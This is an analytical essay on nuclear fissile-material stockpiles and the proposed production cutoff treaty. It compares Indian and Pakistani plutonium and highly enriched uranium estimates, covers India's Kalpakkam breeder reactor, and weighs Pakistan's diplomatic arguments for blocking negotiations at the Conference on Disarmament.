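Russia and the United States have about 90% of the roughly 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. They have an even larger share of the 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, with 672 tonnes in Russia and 361 in the United States. The Russian estimate is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, which is more than the combined weapons stocks of every state except those two.

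The two stocks total about 1,240 tonnes. That is less than the "thousands of tons" Pakistan claimed, but it supports Pakistan's argument equally well. The argument depends on how much material a state has beyond what is in its warheads, and even France, with only a few tonnes, has plenty.

The table leaves out material that governments have promised not to use in weapons, and a government can withdraw such a promise. Russia stores 25 tonnes of plutonium from old weapons at Mayak, in the Urals, under such a promise, but a law it enacted in October 2025 may have withdrawn the promise, according to IPFM's appendix to Kristensen and Korda. That plutonium would add 5,000 warhead-equivalents.

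Britain is a less clear case than France. It has shown that it is willing to build more warheads after a production halt, but there is no good evidence yet that it has done so. It stopped producing HEU for weapons in 1962 and plutonium in 1995, and in 2021 it raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. At 5 kilograms each, 260 warheads would need 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, well under half of what Britain has. But Kristensen and Korda do not think that its arsenal grew in 2025, and an increase would be hard to confirm because Britain has stopped publishing its warhead numbers. Its replacement warhead, the Astraea, is unlikely to enter service before the late 2030s.

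China is a better second example. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and they expect it to keep growing. According to IPFM's appendix, China stopped producing HEU in 1987 and military plutonium in 1991, although it has never declared a halt. If those dates are right, China has been expanding its arsenal with plutonium that is at least 35 years old.

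China may not be able to make new warheads from old plutonium for much longer. At 5 kilograms per warhead, its plutonium would not cover even the warheads it is thought to have, so either its warheads use less or one of the estimates is wrong. At 4 kilograms, it has enough for about 725 warheads, some 100 more than it has now, and a much larger arsenal would need new plutonium. China has finished building two reprocessing plants near Jinta, in Gansu province, and the appendix lists their purpose as uncertain. A production cutoff with inspections would stop China from using those plants for weapons. If its arsenal keeps growing at the recent rate, the cutoff could limit it within a few years. France could still double its arsenal under the same treaty.

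### Tritium, factories, delivery systems and money

Besides fissile material, modern warheads use small amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive yield. Half of any tritium stock decays in about twelve years, so a state has to keep making it. In December 2009 France shut down the two reactors that made its tritium. Without another source, its stock would have shrunk by about 60% by 2026. Vautrin acknowledged that France could not rely on old tritium as it could on old plutonium. In March 2024 the government announced a plan to make tritium in a civilian power reactor at Civaux, in western France.

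Tritium is not a fissile material, so a cutoff treaty would not stop France from making it. The shortage could slow the expansion until Civaux supplies enough, but it would not set a permanent limit the way a ban on plutonium production would.

France also needs factories, and missiles and aircraft to carry the warheads. In *Time for Strategic Clarity*, an interview published by the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, Vautrin said that Valduc has a central role in designing, producing and maintaining warheads, and that some 700 companies form the core of the wider nuclear industry. She set 2035 as the deadline for renewing the missiles and the submarines and aircraft that carry them. By then France also plans to base two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft at Luxeuil, in eastern France. Kristensen and Korda expect this to roughly double France's present fleet of about 50 such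 aircraft and to require more warheads. France might be able to add warheads to its submarines sooner if some of their missiles now carry fewer than the maximum of six.

Such schedules often slip, even in the largest programmes. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late. Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian delays partly to sanctions and to competition from conventional weapons production for the war in Ukraine.

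The costs are already high for France. Warheads and missiles take up about a quarter of its 2026 military equipment budget, and nearly a third once the submarines, aircraft and supporting forces are included, according to de Cordoue's *Les paramètres industriels d'une dissuasion nucléaire élargie* (Institut Jacques Delors, 2026). Nuclear deterrence takes up 13% of the whole defence budget, according to Anews' *French DM says nuclear deterrence already 13% of defense spending* (2026). The government plans to add €36 billion to its €413 billion defence plan for 2024 to 2030, but that money has to pay for drones, air defence and much else besides the new warheads.

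All these limits make it slower to turn old material into warheads, but a government can overcome them with time and money. Under a production ban it could not legally make more fissile material for weapons, however much it spent. So Pakistan's second premise holds for any state that has unused material and the industry to use it, though the result could take a decade or more to appear. Other governments would have some warning, because new submarines and air bases are hard to hide. Counting the warheads would be much harder, now that France and Britain have stopped publishing the numbers.

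## Whether India's stockpile is larger than Pakistan's

By weight, India has about three times as much separated plutonium and HEU as Pakistan, but India says it will use most of it in reactors. Pakistan probably has more than twice as much material for weapons as India. Pakistan's third premise, that India's stock is larger, therefore depends on how one counts the roughly 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium that India keeps outside safeguards.

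### The latest estimates

IPFM's appendix to Kristensen and Korda gives these figures for the beginning of 2025, in tonnes:

| Material | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| HEU for weapons | none known | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| HEU for submarine reactors | 6.1 ± 2.4 | none known |
| Separated reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 11 ± 6 | none known |

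IPFM believes that India enriches uranium to between 30 and 45%, which is high enough for a submarine reactor but well below weapon grade. The 6.1-tonne figure is based on 30% enrichment.

A year earlier, IPFM estimated India's stocks at 0.7 ± 0.16 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, 9.9 ± 5.3 tonnes of unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium and 5.7 ± 2 tonnes of HEU. It estimated Pakistan's at 0.58 tonnes of plutonium and 5.3 ± 1.5 tonnes of HEU. All five estimates have since risen, but by much less than the margins of error, so the choice of year makes little difference.

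The table includes only material that has not been in a reactor since its separation or enrichment, so it leaves out the plutonium still inside spent fuel. It also omits 0.4 tonnes of Indian civil plutonium under IAEA safeguards.

### The count under different rules

Using their 2009 figures, Mian and Nayyar calculated 140 warhead-equivalents for India and 100 for Pakistan, which they called roughly similar holdings. They also estimated that India had separated almost 7 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, enough for about 700 more warheads at 10 kilograms each. Including it raises India's total to about 840. So even in 2009, the "wide disparity" that Pakistani ambassadors had complained of since 1998 appeared only if one counted the reactor-grade plutonium.

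The next table applies the same conversion assumptions to the 2025 stocks. Each range in brackets runs from the sum of the lowest published estimate for each material to the sum of the highest, so it is as wide as the margins of error allow.

| What counts | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | 146 (112–180) | 124 (82–166) |
| All material for weapons | 146 (112–180) | 344 (238–450) |
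| All material for weapons, and submarine HEU after further enrichment | 227 (161–293) | 344 (238–450) |
| All material for weapons, and unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium | 1,246 (612–1,880) | 344 (238–450) |

Counting only weapon material, Pakistan is now well ahead, and the highest estimate for India is below the lowest for Pakistan. Different conversion assumptions would not change this. Pakistan's plutonium is enough for 124 warheads, so India would be level only if Pakistan's 5.5 tonnes of HEU made no more than 22 warheads. Each would have to use 250 kilograms, ten times what Mian and Nayyar assume. More advanced designs would widen Pakistan's lead, because a warhead that combines plutonium and HEU needs less HEU.

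Pakistan's stockpile probably overtook India's some time ago. In June 2014, Zamir Akram told the Conference on Disarmament that Pakistan would go on blocking the talks because of the "asymmetry of stocks in our region". At the time, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that India had 0.57 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, and that Pakistan had 0.17 tonnes of plutonium and 3.1 tonnes of weapon-grade highly enriched uranium. That comes to 114 warhead-equivalents for India and 158 for Pakistan.

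A Pakistani general might still prefer to compare only plutonium. Plutonium warheads are lighter and more compact, and Mian and Nayyar list the wish to move to them among the reasons Pakistan's military planners oppose a cutoff. India is slightly ahead in plutonium, by 146 to 124, but the two ranges overlap so much that Pakistan could equally well be ahead.

India's submarine fuel is only 30% uranium-235, so 6.1 tonnes of it would yield at most about 2 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90%, enough for some 80 warheads. To make them, India would have to give up the fuel for its submarines. Even if it did, Pakistan would probably still have more.

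India's stockpile is clearly larger than Pakistan's only if its reactor-grade plutonium is counted. In that case, even the lowest estimate for India, enough for 612 warheads, is above the highest for Pakistan, 450. On weapon material alone, India trails Pakistan by 198 warheads, and it could close that gap with about 2 of its 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium. If every estimate were wrong in the direction that favours Pakistan, India would need 3.4 tonnes out of 5.

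### Warheads already built

Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. They base these numbers mainly on counts of missiles and aircraft, usually assuming one warhead per launcher. They assign 164 Indian warheads and 162 Pakistani ones to particular launchers. The other 26 Indian and 8 Pakistani warheads are in storage, and the two states might have made them for missiles not yet in service. This last group, which Kristensen and Korda mark as uncertain, accounts for 18 of the 20 warheads in India's lead.

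At 5 kilograms of plutonium each, India's estimated 190 warheads would take 950 kilograms, which is more than the top of IPFM's range. Either India uses less plutonium in each warhead, about 3.8 kilograms if the 730-kilogram estimate is right, or the warhead or plutonium estimate is wrong. In any case, India seems to have little weapon-grade plutonium to spare, while Pakistan's 170 warheads would take only about half of the material it is thought to have.

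This weakens Pakistan's second premise. If only weapon material counts, Pakistan, not India, could keep adding warheads after a cutoff.

Pakistan may have more than 170 warheads, in which case its reserve would be smaller than it looks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) gave the same total of 170 as in 2023, although Pakistan had continued to produce fissile material, and warned of considerable uncertainty in its estimate. Earlier forecasts were too low. In 1999, for example, the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected Pakistan to have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020.

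Pakistan's forecast for India has so far been too high. According to Mian and Nayyar, Zamir Akram claimed in February 2010 that India was aiming for 400 weapons. Sixteen years later, India has fewer than half that. Even at 3.8 kilograms each, 400 warheads would need about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium, twice India's weapon-grade stock, so India would have to produce far more weapon-grade plutonium or use some of its reactor-grade plutonium.

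India's arsenal is also not meant only for Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda say that over the past decade India has put more resources into longer-range weapons that seem to be aimed at China, although its rivalry with Pakistan still heavily influences its planning. A Pakistani planner would reply, correctly, that aircraft and most missiles made with China in mind could also be used against Pakistan. Still, parity with India's total is a demanding standard, since India has two nuclear-armed rivals to deter.

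### Whether reactor-grade plutonium should count

The physics is largely undisputed. IPFM's appendix describes reactor-grade plutonium as usable even in a first-generation weapon design, although it gives off more neutrons, gamma rays and heat than designers would like. Mian and Nayyar mention unconfirmed reports that at least one of India's 1998 tests used plutonium below weapon grade.

The disagreement is about India's intentions. IPFM lists the reactor-grade plutonium in its appendix as "not directly available for weapons" because India intends it for breeder reactors, and notes that the first of these already uses it as fuel. In October 2026 the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Ajit Kumar Mohanty, repeated this plan in an interview in Business Standard's *Private sector may invest ₹7.5 trillion in nuke sector*. Plutonium from India's uranium reactors would fuel the breeders,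 which would help the country use its large thorium reserves.

No inspector checks that the plutonium stays in this programme. India left the plutonium out of the safeguards agreement it signed with the IAEA in February 2009, and it does not submit the yearly plutonium declarations that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Japan send to the agency. IPFM's profile of India calls the material a "strategic stockpile" that could be used to produce unsafeguarded plutonium in the future.

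Pakistan has wanted this plutonium counted since at least February 2010, when Zamir Akram complained that a cutoff treaty might not cover "other bomb making materials such as reactor grade Plutonium". In 2014 he extended the demand to reactor-grade plutonium and spent fuel from any unsafeguarded reactor, which in practice meant India's. Mian and Nayyar estimated in 2010 that the spent fuel from Pakistan's own two power reactors contained about 1.2 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, enough for 120 warheads at about 10 kg each, but that fuel was under IAEA safeguards. Pakistan's demand therefore applies the same rule to both countries, though the rule favors Pakistan.

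How much India's reactor-grade plutonium should count depends on what India would do after a cutoff. India has no need to put this plutonium into warheads today because its Dhruva reactor near Mumbai makes weapon-grade plutonium. A treaty would stop Dhruva's production for weapons. India has few spare kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, so its reactor-grade stock would then be the only large source of material for new warheads, and a treaty that banned only the production of material would still let India build them. India's present plans are a poor guide to what it would do then, especially if China's arsenal were still growing.

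But India's breeder programme needs the plutonium. IPFM thinks about 2 tonnes may already have gone into fuel for a small test reactor and the first core of the large breeder at Kalpakkam. If the 11 tonnes include this fuel, India has about 9 tonnes left, still enough for 900 warheads. Each new load of fuel would use up more, at least until India can recycle the breeder's own plutonium.

It seems right to count some of India's reactor-grade plutonium but not all of it, because India still has an energy programme but could decide to use the plutonium for weapons. Pakistan's premise is true only in a weaker form. India does not have more material set aside for weapons, but it could overtake Pakistan by using a fraction of its uninspected reactor-grade plutonium.

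### The breeder reactor at Kalpakkam

India could also use its reactor-grade plutonium indirectly, by using it to fuel a breeder reactor that makes weapon-grade plutonium. The core of the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor holds fuel containing reactor-grade plutonium, and a "blanket" of uranium, mostly uranium-238, surrounds it. Neutrons that escape the core turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. Because fewer neutrons reach the blanket than the core, little of this plutonium becomes heavier isotopes, so it is weapon-grade.

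The reactor burns plutonium that is poorly suited to weapons in its core and produces new plutonium that is well suited to them in its blanket. India would then have to take the blanket out and separate its plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant.

Mian and Nayyar estimated that the reactor could make 90 to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year if it ran a reasonable share of the time. That would be enough for 18 to 28 warheads a year, and three to five times as much as they thought India was producing annually in 2009. France had already used its Phénix breeder to make plutonium for weapons. But Mian and Nayyar warned that most breeders worldwide had broken down often and taken a long time to repair.

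India has had trouble starting the reactor. Construction began in 2004, and operation was due to begin in 2010, according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). By 2026 the estimated cost had more than doubled, from ₹3,492 crore to ₹8,181 crore (a crore is ten million). The reactor achieved its first controlled chain reaction on 6 April 2026, the Department of Atomic Energy announced the next day in *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026).

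A reactor can reach that milestone, called criticality, before it runs at full power. The Government of India (2025) had told parliament to expect full power by December 2026. The operator, BHAVINI, said on 4 September 2026, in reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it was still commissioning the reactor. The Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak reported that BHAVINI now expects to finish by March 2027. In October, Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026) described full operation as still in the future.

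The plant meant to reprocess the breeder's spent fuel is even further behind schedule. India planned to open it in 2014 and now expects to do so in December 2029. Unless India reprocesses the blanket elsewhere, it will probably get no weapon-grade plutonium from the breeder before 2030.

The reactor appears to be outside safeguards. India made the reactor's fuel from plutonium it had kept out of the 2009 agreement, and IPFM's remark about a stockpile for producing "unsafeguarded plutonium" makes sense only if India plans to run its breeders without inspectors. Nothing currently prevents India from using the blanket's plutonium in warheads.

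A cutoff treaty would change that, because plutonium from the blanket would be new production. Even the narrow Russian definition, which covers only weapon-grade material, would include it. India could keep running the reactor for electricity, but if the treaty had any verification, it would have to accept safeguards on the plutonium. The treaty would not cover the 11 tonnes, so India could still use that plutonium directly in warheads. Pakistan therefore has a reason to want a treaty if it is worried about the breeder, but it can object to one that covers only production because of the existing reactor-grade plutonium.

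### How outsiders estimate the stocks

Neither India nor Pakistan publishes its military stocks, so every figure here is an estimate. For plutonium, analysts use a reactor's size and running time to estimate how much plutonium its fuel contains, then estimate how much of that fuel the state has reprocessed. For HEU, they start from the capacity of the enrichment plants. They then subtract what the state has used, for example in nuclear tests. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), a Washington research group, based its estimates for Pakistan on earlier studies, commercial satellite images, decades of press reports and declassified documents.

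Each step involves guesswork. The estimate of 0.62 tonnes of Pakistani plutonium assumes that Pakistan separates the plutonium from all four of its production reactors at Khushab, in Punjab. If it had separated only half, its total would fall from 344 warhead-equivalents to 282, still well above India's 146. The HEU estimate matters more. It assumes that Pakistan has made 5.6 tonnes of HEU and used about 100 kilograms in tests. Pakistan's main enrichment plant, at Kahuta, has an estimated capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 separative work units a year, but IPFM gives no figure for a second plant at Gadwal. IPFM is also uncertain about the plants' operating history and Pakistan's uranium supply.

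Changes in the estimates suggest that the margins of error may also be too narrow. Mian and Nayyar credited India with about 700 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in 2009, but IPFM's 2014 estimate was only 570 kilograms, even though India had kept producing it. The estimate of separated reactor-grade plutonium also fell, from almost 7 tonnes to 5. As far as anyone knows, India did not use up this material, so the analysts had probably revised their view of its past production. If the lower figures are closer to the truth, India's lead of 40 warhead-equivalents in 2009 was smaller than estimated or did not exist.

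Forecasts have been less accurate. Mian and Nayyar expected India to have 1,000 to 1,500 kilograms of weapon plutonium by 2020, but the latest estimate, for 2025, is about half the top of that range. They expected Pakistan to have a little over 2.5 tonnes of HEU by 2020, but the estimate for 2025 is more than twice that. Both errors made Pakistan's future position in weapon material look worse in 2010 than it turned out to be.

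Governments can publish totals without giving away their weapon designs. Britain declared that it had 21.9 tonnes of military HEU in 2002, and in 2012 the United States declared 95.4 tonnes of plutonium. But both had stopped producing years earlier and had more than they needed, so they risked little by publishing. India and Pakistan are still building up their arsenals. If either published a low figure, its rival would learn how few weapons it might have to destroy in a first strike, and a high figure would give the rival a reason to produce more.

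Publishing stockpile figures would also be awkward for both countries in Geneva. If IPFM's estimates are right, Pakistan would have to admit that it has more weapon material than India, after years of blocking talks on the grounds that India's stockpile was larger. India would have to say how much reactor-grade plutonium it has, and would face questions about why none of it is under safeguards.

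## Whether a halt would freeze the gap or stop it growing

If India can make fissile material faster than Pakistan, a production cutoff ought to help Pakistan. India would keep its lead, but without a cutoff that lead would grow every year. So when Pakistan's diplomats stress India's capacity to produce, they strengthen the case for a halt.

In October 2011, the interviewer in Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance* asked Zamir Akram, then Pakistan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, whether Pakistan would rather hold the gap where it was than let it grow, even if India was somewhat ahead. Akram said no, arguing that Pakistan needed time to build up enough material for a credible deterrent and that India could get round a cutoff through its civil nuclear programme. Since nobody knew how much India would produce, he said, Pakistan had to start compensating at once.

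### The gap with and without a halt

Call today's gap *G*, India's yearly production *i* and Pakistan's *p*, all in warhead-equivalents. Without a halt, the gap after *t* years is

*G* + (*i* − *p*) × *t*

If both states obey a halt, the gap between their stockpiles stays at its current size, *G*. So if India would otherwise produce faster than Pakistan, a halt leaves Pakistan better off than no halt would, and the benefit grows with time.

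Mian and Nayyar's 2009 figures put the gap at 40 warheads, with India adding about six a year. Pakistan had one plutonium reactor running at Khushab, which could make about 11 kilograms a year, enough for two warheads, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*. If these had been the only additions, the gap would have reached 80 after ten years. Mian and Nayyar also estimated that India could make up to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year in its unsafeguarded power reactors, enough for 40 more warheads. At that rate, the gap after ten years would have been 480, compared with 40 under a halt.

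A halt can still hurt the state that is behind if that state is producing faster than its rival, if its rival can evade the ban, or if the state behind needs a certain number of weapons more than it needs a small gap. Akram relied mainly on the last two arguments. Judging by the figures since then, the first is at least as important.

### Who produces faster now

Pakistan now produces far more weapon material than India. It had about 410 kilograms of plutonium and 3.9 tonnes of HEU at the beginning of 2020, according to IPFM figures quoted by Asian Lite. Five years later, IPFM's estimates were 620 kilograms and 5.5 tonnes. That is an average increase of 42 kilograms of plutonium and 320 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for about 21 warheads. Some of the increase may reflect revised estimates, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists separately estimates that Pakistan produces enough material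 for 14 to 27 warheads a year. It estimates that Pakistan adds only 5 to 10 warheads a year, which would leave the rest of the material in reserve.

India makes its weapon-grade plutonium in a single reactor, Dhruva. In *Reassessing Nuclear South Asia*, by Rosenstein, Chari and colleagues (2010), the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that Dhruva produces enough for five weapons a year. A second, smaller production reactor, CIRUS, closed in 2010, according to IPFM. India reportedly plans another reactor of Dhruva's size, which would roughly double the country's output of weapon-grade plutonium. Its stock of separated reactor-grade plutonium is growing faster, from about 5 tonnes in IPFM's 2014 estimate to 11 tonnes at the start of 2025. That is an increase of about half a tonne a year, or 50 warhead-equivalents, though the margin of error on the 2025 figure alone is 6 tonnes.

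The table puts these rates into the formula, with all figures in warhead-equivalents. A negative gap means that Pakistan is ahead.

| What counts | Gap now | India's yearly output | Pakistan's yearly output | Gap after ten years without a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | 22 | 5 | 8 | −8 |
| All material for weapons | −198 | 5 | 21 | −358 |
| All material for weapons, and unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium | 902 | 55 | 21 | 1,242 |

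Pakistan's complaint fits only the top row, where it is behind but catching up. A halt would stop it a little over seven years before it drew level, leaving a gap much smaller than the error in the estimates. If HEU counts, Pakistan has no gap to close. If reactor-grade plutonium counts, Pakistan is far behind and India produces faster, so a halt covering this plutonium would spare Pakistan a gap of 1,242.

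India has more assembled warheads than Pakistan, and its lead has been growing. Kristensen and Korda, in *Indian nuclear forces*, estimated that India had 172 in January 2024. India's total rose to 180 the next year and 190 in 2026, while Pakistan's total stayed at 170, according to Republic World's *India's Nuclear Arsenal Climbs to 190, Moving Past Pakistan*. But India is close to the limit of its weapon-grade plutonium, which the Federation of American Scientists estimates is enough for 140 to 225 warheads, as reported in The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). After a halt, India could not extend its lead for long without using reactor-grade plutonium.

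### What Pakistan gained by waiting

In 2010 it was reasonable to expect the gap to widen. Mian and Nayyar's forecasts for 2020 gave India enough weapon-grade plutonium for 200 to 300 warheads and Pakistan enough material for about 190. The gap would have been 10 to 110 warheads, compared with the 40 that a halt would have preserved. However, they noted that Pakistan's HEU stock could reach as much as 6 tonnes, in which case Pakistan would have overtaken India.

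Pakistan did overtake India in weapon material, and by 2025 a gap of 40 in India's favour had become one of 198 in Pakistan's. India's breeder reactor, due to start in 2010, had still not started, and the extra plutonium from its power reactors had not appeared in anyone's estimates. Judged only by weapon material, Pakistan was better off for having blocked the treaty. But that doesn't mean Akram's reasons were right. He had predicted a surge in Indian production, and Pakistan's position improved because there wasn't one.

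The advantage may not last. The breeder would produce 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, according to an article in South Asian Voices (2026) that sets out the Pakistani case against it. The article counts this as 35 warheads, at 4 kilograms each. At the 5 kilograms used here it is 28, which would raise India's yearly output from 5 warheads to 33, compared with Pakistan's 21. Pakistan's lead of 198 warheads would then disappear in about 16 years, or in less than two with the five breeders that the article treats as the worst case.

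These are upper limits. Mistry thought only a quarter to a third of the breeder's plutonium would be weapon-grade, and that India might need all of it to fuel more breeders. India is unlikely to separate any of it before 2030. Still, if the breeder works as designed, Pakistan's lead in weapon material will probably peak in the early 2030s. A halt at about that time would suit Pakistan better than one in 2010 would have. Mian and Nayyar thought five years was a reasonable time to negotiate the treaty, so Pakistan would have to let talks begin soon to get a halt by then.

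South Asian Voices draws the opposite conclusion from a different comparison. Before the breeder started, India's unsafeguarded reactors had a capacity of 2,446 megawatts of electricity, 39 times the 62-megawatt equivalent of Pakistan's production reactors, which generate no electricity. But Pakistan makes most of its weapon material in centrifuges, not reactors, and India runs its power reactors in a way that produces reactor-grade plutonium. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of what either state produces, though it is a fair measure of what India could do if it reorganised its nuclear industry around weapons.

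### How the waiver frees Indian uranium

Akram called the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver for India the "game changer". He argued that India could run its civil reactors on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Pakistan's National Command Authority had made much the same argument in August 2007, before the waiver and before Pakistan accepted the 2009 programme of work.

The saved uranium matters because making weapon-grade plutonium takes so much of it. India's heavy-water power reactors run on natural uranium, and operators have to replace the fuel much sooner to make weapon-grade plutonium than they would to generate electricity. A 220-megawatt reactor normally needs about 45 tonnes of uranium dioxide a year, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute. This contains about 40 tonnes of uranium. Mistry estimated that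 the same reactor would use 190 tonnes of uranium a year to make 150 to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium.

The difference is about 150 tonnes, roughly the yearly needs of four normally operated reactors of that size. Under the American deal, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, which allowed it to buy fuel for them abroad. In 2010 it put two reactors in Rajasthan under safeguards and fuelled them with imported uranium. Every safeguarded reactor that uses foreign fuel leaves more Indian uranium for the eight power reactors outside safeguards. This happens without anyone smuggling material out of a civil reactor or using the imported uranium in weapons.

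So Akram was right that the waiver made a much faster Indian build-up possible. But India would also have to refuel the reactors faster and reprocess far more spent fuel, and Mian and Nayyar saw both as practical obstacles. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that India would do this. In Arms Control Wonk's *Pakistan and the FMCT* (2012), he argued that India had dedicated military plants and that giving up electricity to make bombs would be politically costly at home. He thought Pakistani analysts were assuming that India's civil-military relations were like Pakistan's.

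The published estimates support Krepon, though not as strongly as they seem to. India's weapon-grade plutonium rose by only about 160 kilograms between IPFM's 2014 estimate and its estimate for the start of 2025. One power reactor used in the way Mistry described could have made that much in a year. But analysts base their estimates on the reactors they believe India uses for weapons, so their totals would miss a power reactor that India had quietly switched to weapons production. Under the deal, India also agreed to close one of its two military reactors, CIRUS, and so lost nearly 30% of its dedicated production capacity.

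Pakistani writers also weaken the argument when they deny that India was ever short of uranium. South Asian Voices reports that India's known reserves rose from 84,600 tonnes of uranium oxide in 2005 to 425,570 tonnes in December 2024. It cites a 2016 Pakistani assessment that about 195,000 tonnes would fuel India's unsafeguarded reactors for over a century. If so, India never needed imports to build more weapons. Imports might still matter, since Indian ore is low-grade and expensive to process, and Mistry blamed limited milling for India's reactors running at only 50 to 60% of capacity in the 2000s. In that case the waiver saved India money and time, which is less than Akram claimed.

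More important for the treaty, a cutoff would legally bar India from turning the domestic uranium freed by the waiver into plutonium for warheads, though India could still mine it and use it in power reactors. The waiver therefore gives Pakistan a reason to worry about having no treaty.

### A ban that leaks through civil reactors

Akram answered that there was "no real guarantee" that India would not divert material from its civil programme, and that a cutoff would therefore leave Pakistan vulnerable.

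Suppose the ban leaks, so that India can go on adding *L* warhead-equivalents a year while Pakistan stops completely. The gap after *t* years is then *G* + *L* × *t*, so the ban is worse for Pakistan than no ban if *L* is greater than *i* − *p*. When Pakistan is the faster producer, *i* − *p* is negative, so even a ban with no leak leaves it worse off. When India is faster, Pakistan is still better off with the ban if the leak is small, but not if it is large.

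The treaty's definition of fissile material could create a large leak without cheating. If the treaty covered only weapon-grade material, as Russia has proposed, Pakistan would have to stop all its production for weapons. India would have to stop Dhruva's production for weapons but could go on separating half a tonne of reactor-grade plutonium a year without inspections. If all of that plutonium counts as weapons material, the gap would grow by 50 warheads a year under the ban, compared with 34 without it. Mian and Nayyar estimated that India's eight unsafeguarded power reactors could produce even more, about 1,250 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 125 warheads, though India could not separate all of it at the time.

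Under a broader definition, like the American one, India would have to put newly separated reactor-grade plutonium under safeguards, and the gap would stay at 902. Pakistan therefore has good reason to insist on a broad definition and strict verification, but it could demand both in the negotiations. Krepon's scepticism about diversion would also matter less, because inspectors would be checking.

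India might resist such terms. According to South Asian Voices, Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, acknowledged that India could not put the breeder under safeguards and still maintain its "minimum credible deterrent". Indian experts have also explained the exemption as a way to protect the reactor's design and keep control of its operation. Kakodkar's remark supports Pakistan's suspicions and deserves more weight than that explanation, because he had no reason to invent a military purpose.

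That leaves secret diversion from reactors already under safeguards. Akram called the monitoring inadequate but gave no example. The amounts diverted would have to be large to justify his position. At present rates, Pakistan adds 16 more warhead-equivalents of weapon material a year than India does, and giving up that advantage would be a loss for Pakistan even if India never cheated.

### A sufficient number

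Akram also answered that Pakistan had to reach a certain amount of material, even if the gap grew in the meantime. "What the number is, I can't tell you", he said, because it depended on what India would do. He wanted any gap to be less than "huge" and Pakistan to be able to strike back despite it.

If a country needs a fixed number of weapons to be safe, it could be rational for it to refuse a halt even against a faster rival. Suppose that in 2011 Pakistan had enough fissile material for 100 warheads, needed 200 to be safe, and could add eight a year. Suppose India had enough for 140 and could add 46 a year, its existing six plus the 40 that Mian and Nayyar thought its power reactors could provide. After about 12 years, Pakistan would have its 200 and India would have about 700. The gap would have grown from 40 to 500, but Pakistan would prefer this to staying at 100 if 200 weapons were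 enough to deter India however many India had.

The interviewer saw that if the number Pakistan needs rises with India's arsenal, Pakistan may never reach it. Suppose Pakistan needs half as many warheads as India has. With India adding 46 a year, Pakistan would have to add 23 a year to keep that ratio, and adding eight would leave it further behind. Akram answered by repeating that India's potential was growing and that India might divert material. He needed a fairly fixed number to justify waiting, but also one that depended on India to explain why he could not name it.

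Pakistan's arsenal has probably passed any size that an outsider in 2011 would have suggested was enough for deterrence. *Ending Pakistan's Nuclear Addiction*, an Arms Control Association editorial from that year, called material for 100 bombs more than enough to deter India. Mistry thought that 100 to 150 deliverable weapons would give India a minimum deterrent against both China and Pakistan. Pakistan now has about 170 warheads and enough material for roughly twice as many, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the country does not have enough launchers for several hundred warheads.

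Sartaj Aziz, the foreign minister in 1998, thought Pakistan's stock was already sufficient then. The biggest change since has been in what Pakistan wants its weapons to do. Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the country's nuclear planning, describes the present policy as "full spectrum deterrence", which includes small weapons for use against an invading army as well as large ones for use against cities. He said Pakistan had developed the short-range Nasr missile because some Indians were looking for room to fight a conventional war, and he expected such an attack to involve eight or nine brigades within two to four days. Stopping brigades takes more warheads than threatening a few cities, so the number needed for a sufficient stock rose.

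Yet by 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, was claiming that Pakistan's superiority in tactical nuclear weapons was internationally recognised. The Bulletin expects Pakistan's arsenal to level off as it completes its current programmes, unless India greatly expands its nuclear or conventional forces. If that is right, a halt would soon do Pakistan little harm. If Pakistan sizes its arsenal to match India's conventional forces, however, it could want more warheads even if India had no more fissile material than Pakistan, and a treaty that covered existing stocks would not help.

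### The price of a waiver

At the end of the interview, Akram said that Pakistan would enter negotiations if it received an NSG waiver like India's, even with an ambiguous mandate, although he would prefer a clearer one. This was surprising because he had earlier called the Shannon mandate "an eyewash" and said that Pakistan could no longer accept ambiguity about stocks.

The interviewer pointed out that a waiver would do little about India's lead in fissile material. Akram replied that the "nuts and bolts" mattered less than the principle that Pakistan should be treated as having the same right as India to a nuclear capability. A waiver would also give Pakistan access to civil nuclear technology.

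Krepon wrote that if Pakistan would trade its objection for status, its security arguments "can't be very serious". That goes a little too far, because Akram offered only to start talks, and Pakistan could still have refused the final text. A waiver might also have had some military value. Mian and Nayyar warned that a bigger civil nuclear industry would let Pakistan channel more money, technology and trained people into its weapons programme.

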